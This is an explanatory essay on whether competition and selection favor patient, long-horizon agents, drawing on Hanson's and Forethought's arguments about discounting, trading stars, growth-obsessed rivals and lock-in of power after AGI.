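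Longer lives may also undermine the prediction that self-regarding desires will die out. Someone who expects to live for a million years has a selfish reason to care about the distant future, so selection for such concern could favor long-lived egoists as much as altruists. Forethought warns that rulers who could live indefinitely would have more reason to entrench themselves, even if they had no ideals to protect.

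### Keeping wealth and influence

Hanson argues that groups with a long view should already be able to buy future influence cheaply, because financial returns have long been higher than economic growth. Suppose a fund owns a millionth of an economy that grows by 3% a year, and the fund earns 5% a year and reinvests everything. If these rates held, the fund would be as large as the whole economy after about 720 years. No medieval fund has come close, so the managers of such funds must have spent the money, lost it or failed to keep others from taking it.

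In the comments on Hanson's post, one reader offered university endowments as a counterexample. Another replied that endowments don't grow very fast and that universities last because their rankings rarely change. Universities do save some of their money despite pressure to spend it, but an owner that wanted only to be as rich as possible in 500 years would behave very differently.

Forethought suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever claimed one could hold it indefinitely. This would protect both patient and impatient owners from seizure, so patient agents could gain only by claiming stars that nobody owned or by trading.

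Trade could still strongly favor patient agents. Suppose a star will start to yield energy in 10,000 years. An owner that discounts at 1% a year gives that energy less than one part in 10⁴³ of the weight of energy today, so it would sell the star for almost nothing to an agent that doesn't discount. If the law allowed such sales, patient agents could acquire most of the distant future's resources in a single round of trading, without waiting centuries for their savings to grow.

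### Would equal weights win?

Even if selection favors patience, it might not favor agents that weigh all dates equally. Suppose three agents with logarithmic utility start with equal fortunes and earn the same return. The first cares only about its wealth in year 1,000, so it spends nothing until then. The second values its consumption in each of the next 1,000 years equally, so it spends 1/1,000 of its wealth in the first year, 1/999 of the remainder in the second, and so on. The third discounts at about 1% a year and spends 1% of its wealth each year.

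| Wealth relative to the first owner | After 500 years | After 900 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about year 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighs all 1,000 years equally | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Discounts at about 1% a year | about 1/150 | about 1/8,500 |

The owner that gives every year equal weight easily beats the one that discounts, but it loses to the one that gives no weight to the years before year 1,000. That owner's advantage is temporary, because it will start to spend in year 1,000, and an owner whose target is year 2,000 will then overtake it. If new owners with later targets keep appearing, most of the wealth will end up with owners that only ever spend it on growth.

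Such an owner might have no concern for the future. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets reward success regardless of reasoning or motive. Blume and Easley describe later work by Rabah Amir and colleagues, who studied investors that all save the same share of their winnings. Under certain conditions, an investor can drive out all the others just by dividing its wealth among assets in proportion to their expected relative payoffs, whatever its goals.

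The motive starts to matter when circumstances change. Suppose someone invents an investment that returns 10% a year for 50 years and then loses everything, while ordinary investments return 5%. An owner with a simple drive to grow as fast as possible buys it. After 50 years, this owner is about ten times as rich as an otherwise similar owner that refused because it cared about year 1,000. The first owner is then ruined. Selection would favor real concern for the future if such investments were common and hurt only those who bought them, but only after the 50 years had passed.

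Selection also can't favor a type that doesn't exist. Alchian compared competition to a race in which the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf." If every agent in a market discounts the future at 1% a year or more, an agent that discounts at 1% can win even though it doesn't weigh the distant future equally.

### Growth for its own sake

A 2025 objection to the claim that selection would be neutral among capable planners is that some agents might value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. These agents would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, whereas most planners hesitate to destroy what they hope to use later.

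For example, two civilizations might each hold 1,000 stars, with 200 unclaimed stars between them. If both expand at a moderate pace, each ends up with 1,100. But if one burns 150 of its own stars to travel faster, it can claim all 200, which leaves it with 1,050 and its rival with 1,000. A planner that wanted as many stars as possible would not do this, because it would end up with 50 fewer. A civilization that wanted a larger share than its rival would do it, and so would one that valued expansion for its own sake.

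If the planner responds in kind, each burns 150 stars, gains 100 and ends up with 950. The planner keeps an equal share but loses another 50 stars that it could have used. Planners that value their final resources can agree with each other to avoid this waste, but a rival that values the race itself has little reason to join them.

Planners may have other disadvantages. A planner that refuses to lie or cause suffering has fewer strategies available. If it must protect fragile people, enemies can threaten them. While it thinks about what is worth doing, a less reflective rival may claim more territory. Copying values accurately also takes resources, which agents that don't care what their successors want can save.

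How much these disadvantages matter depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If defenders do, an agent obsessed with growth can win a race for empty space but can't easily take what a planner already holds. One reader of the 2025 objection estimated about an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space.

### When competition ends

Patient agents also need enough time to accumulate most of the wealth. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth and have a discount factor of 0.99, while everyone else has a factor of 0.96. By the survival index, they would eventually own almost everything, but they would own less than 2% after 20 years and about 18% after 100 years. If something fixed everyone's share at that point, they would permanently hold a minority of the wealth.

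Rapid growth wouldn't necessarily help patient investors catch up sooner, because with logarithmic utility the rate of return doesn't affect the ratio between two fortunes. If AI compressed several centuries of economic growth into a decade, they would gain only a decade's advantage. They would gain more if the investors were fast-thinking machines that discounted by their own sense of time.

Forethought thinks the competition could end early. It expects AGI to make it fairly likely that one country or alliance will become far more powerful than the rest, and a dominant power could prevent new rivals from appearing. Countries might also sign treaties that AI systems enforce indefinitely. Space could fill up quickly, since the Sun may produce enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way.

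A government might be able to secure permanent control in stages. Forethought describes one that secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing it. Forethought calls this process "lock-in escape velocity." The values that last would be those of whoever reached that point first, who might take a long-term view only about keeping power.

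Patient agents may have the most to gain from such a settlement. Suppose an agent values each year of influence equally, apart from discounting, and has a 1% chance each year of losing its influence permanently. If it discounts at 4% a year, its future influence is worth about 20 times one year's influence, and removing the risk raises this to about 25 times. If it discounts at 0.1%, removing the risk raises the value from about 91 times to about 1,000 times. Patient agents might therefore agree to divide the future with their rivals and stop competing long before they own everything.

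Hanson is skeptical that anyone can end competition so easily. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he complains that most people who claim to take a long view debate what they want and assume that somebody will be able to control their rivals. He points out that a firm with slightly high costs will probably survive the next year but may not survive several decades, so competition should matter more to people who look further ahead. A commenter replied that if competition is strong enough, the outcome will be much the same whatever people do now. On this view, people who want to influence the distant future should concentrate on the possibility that competition will be weak, because then their choices can make a difference.
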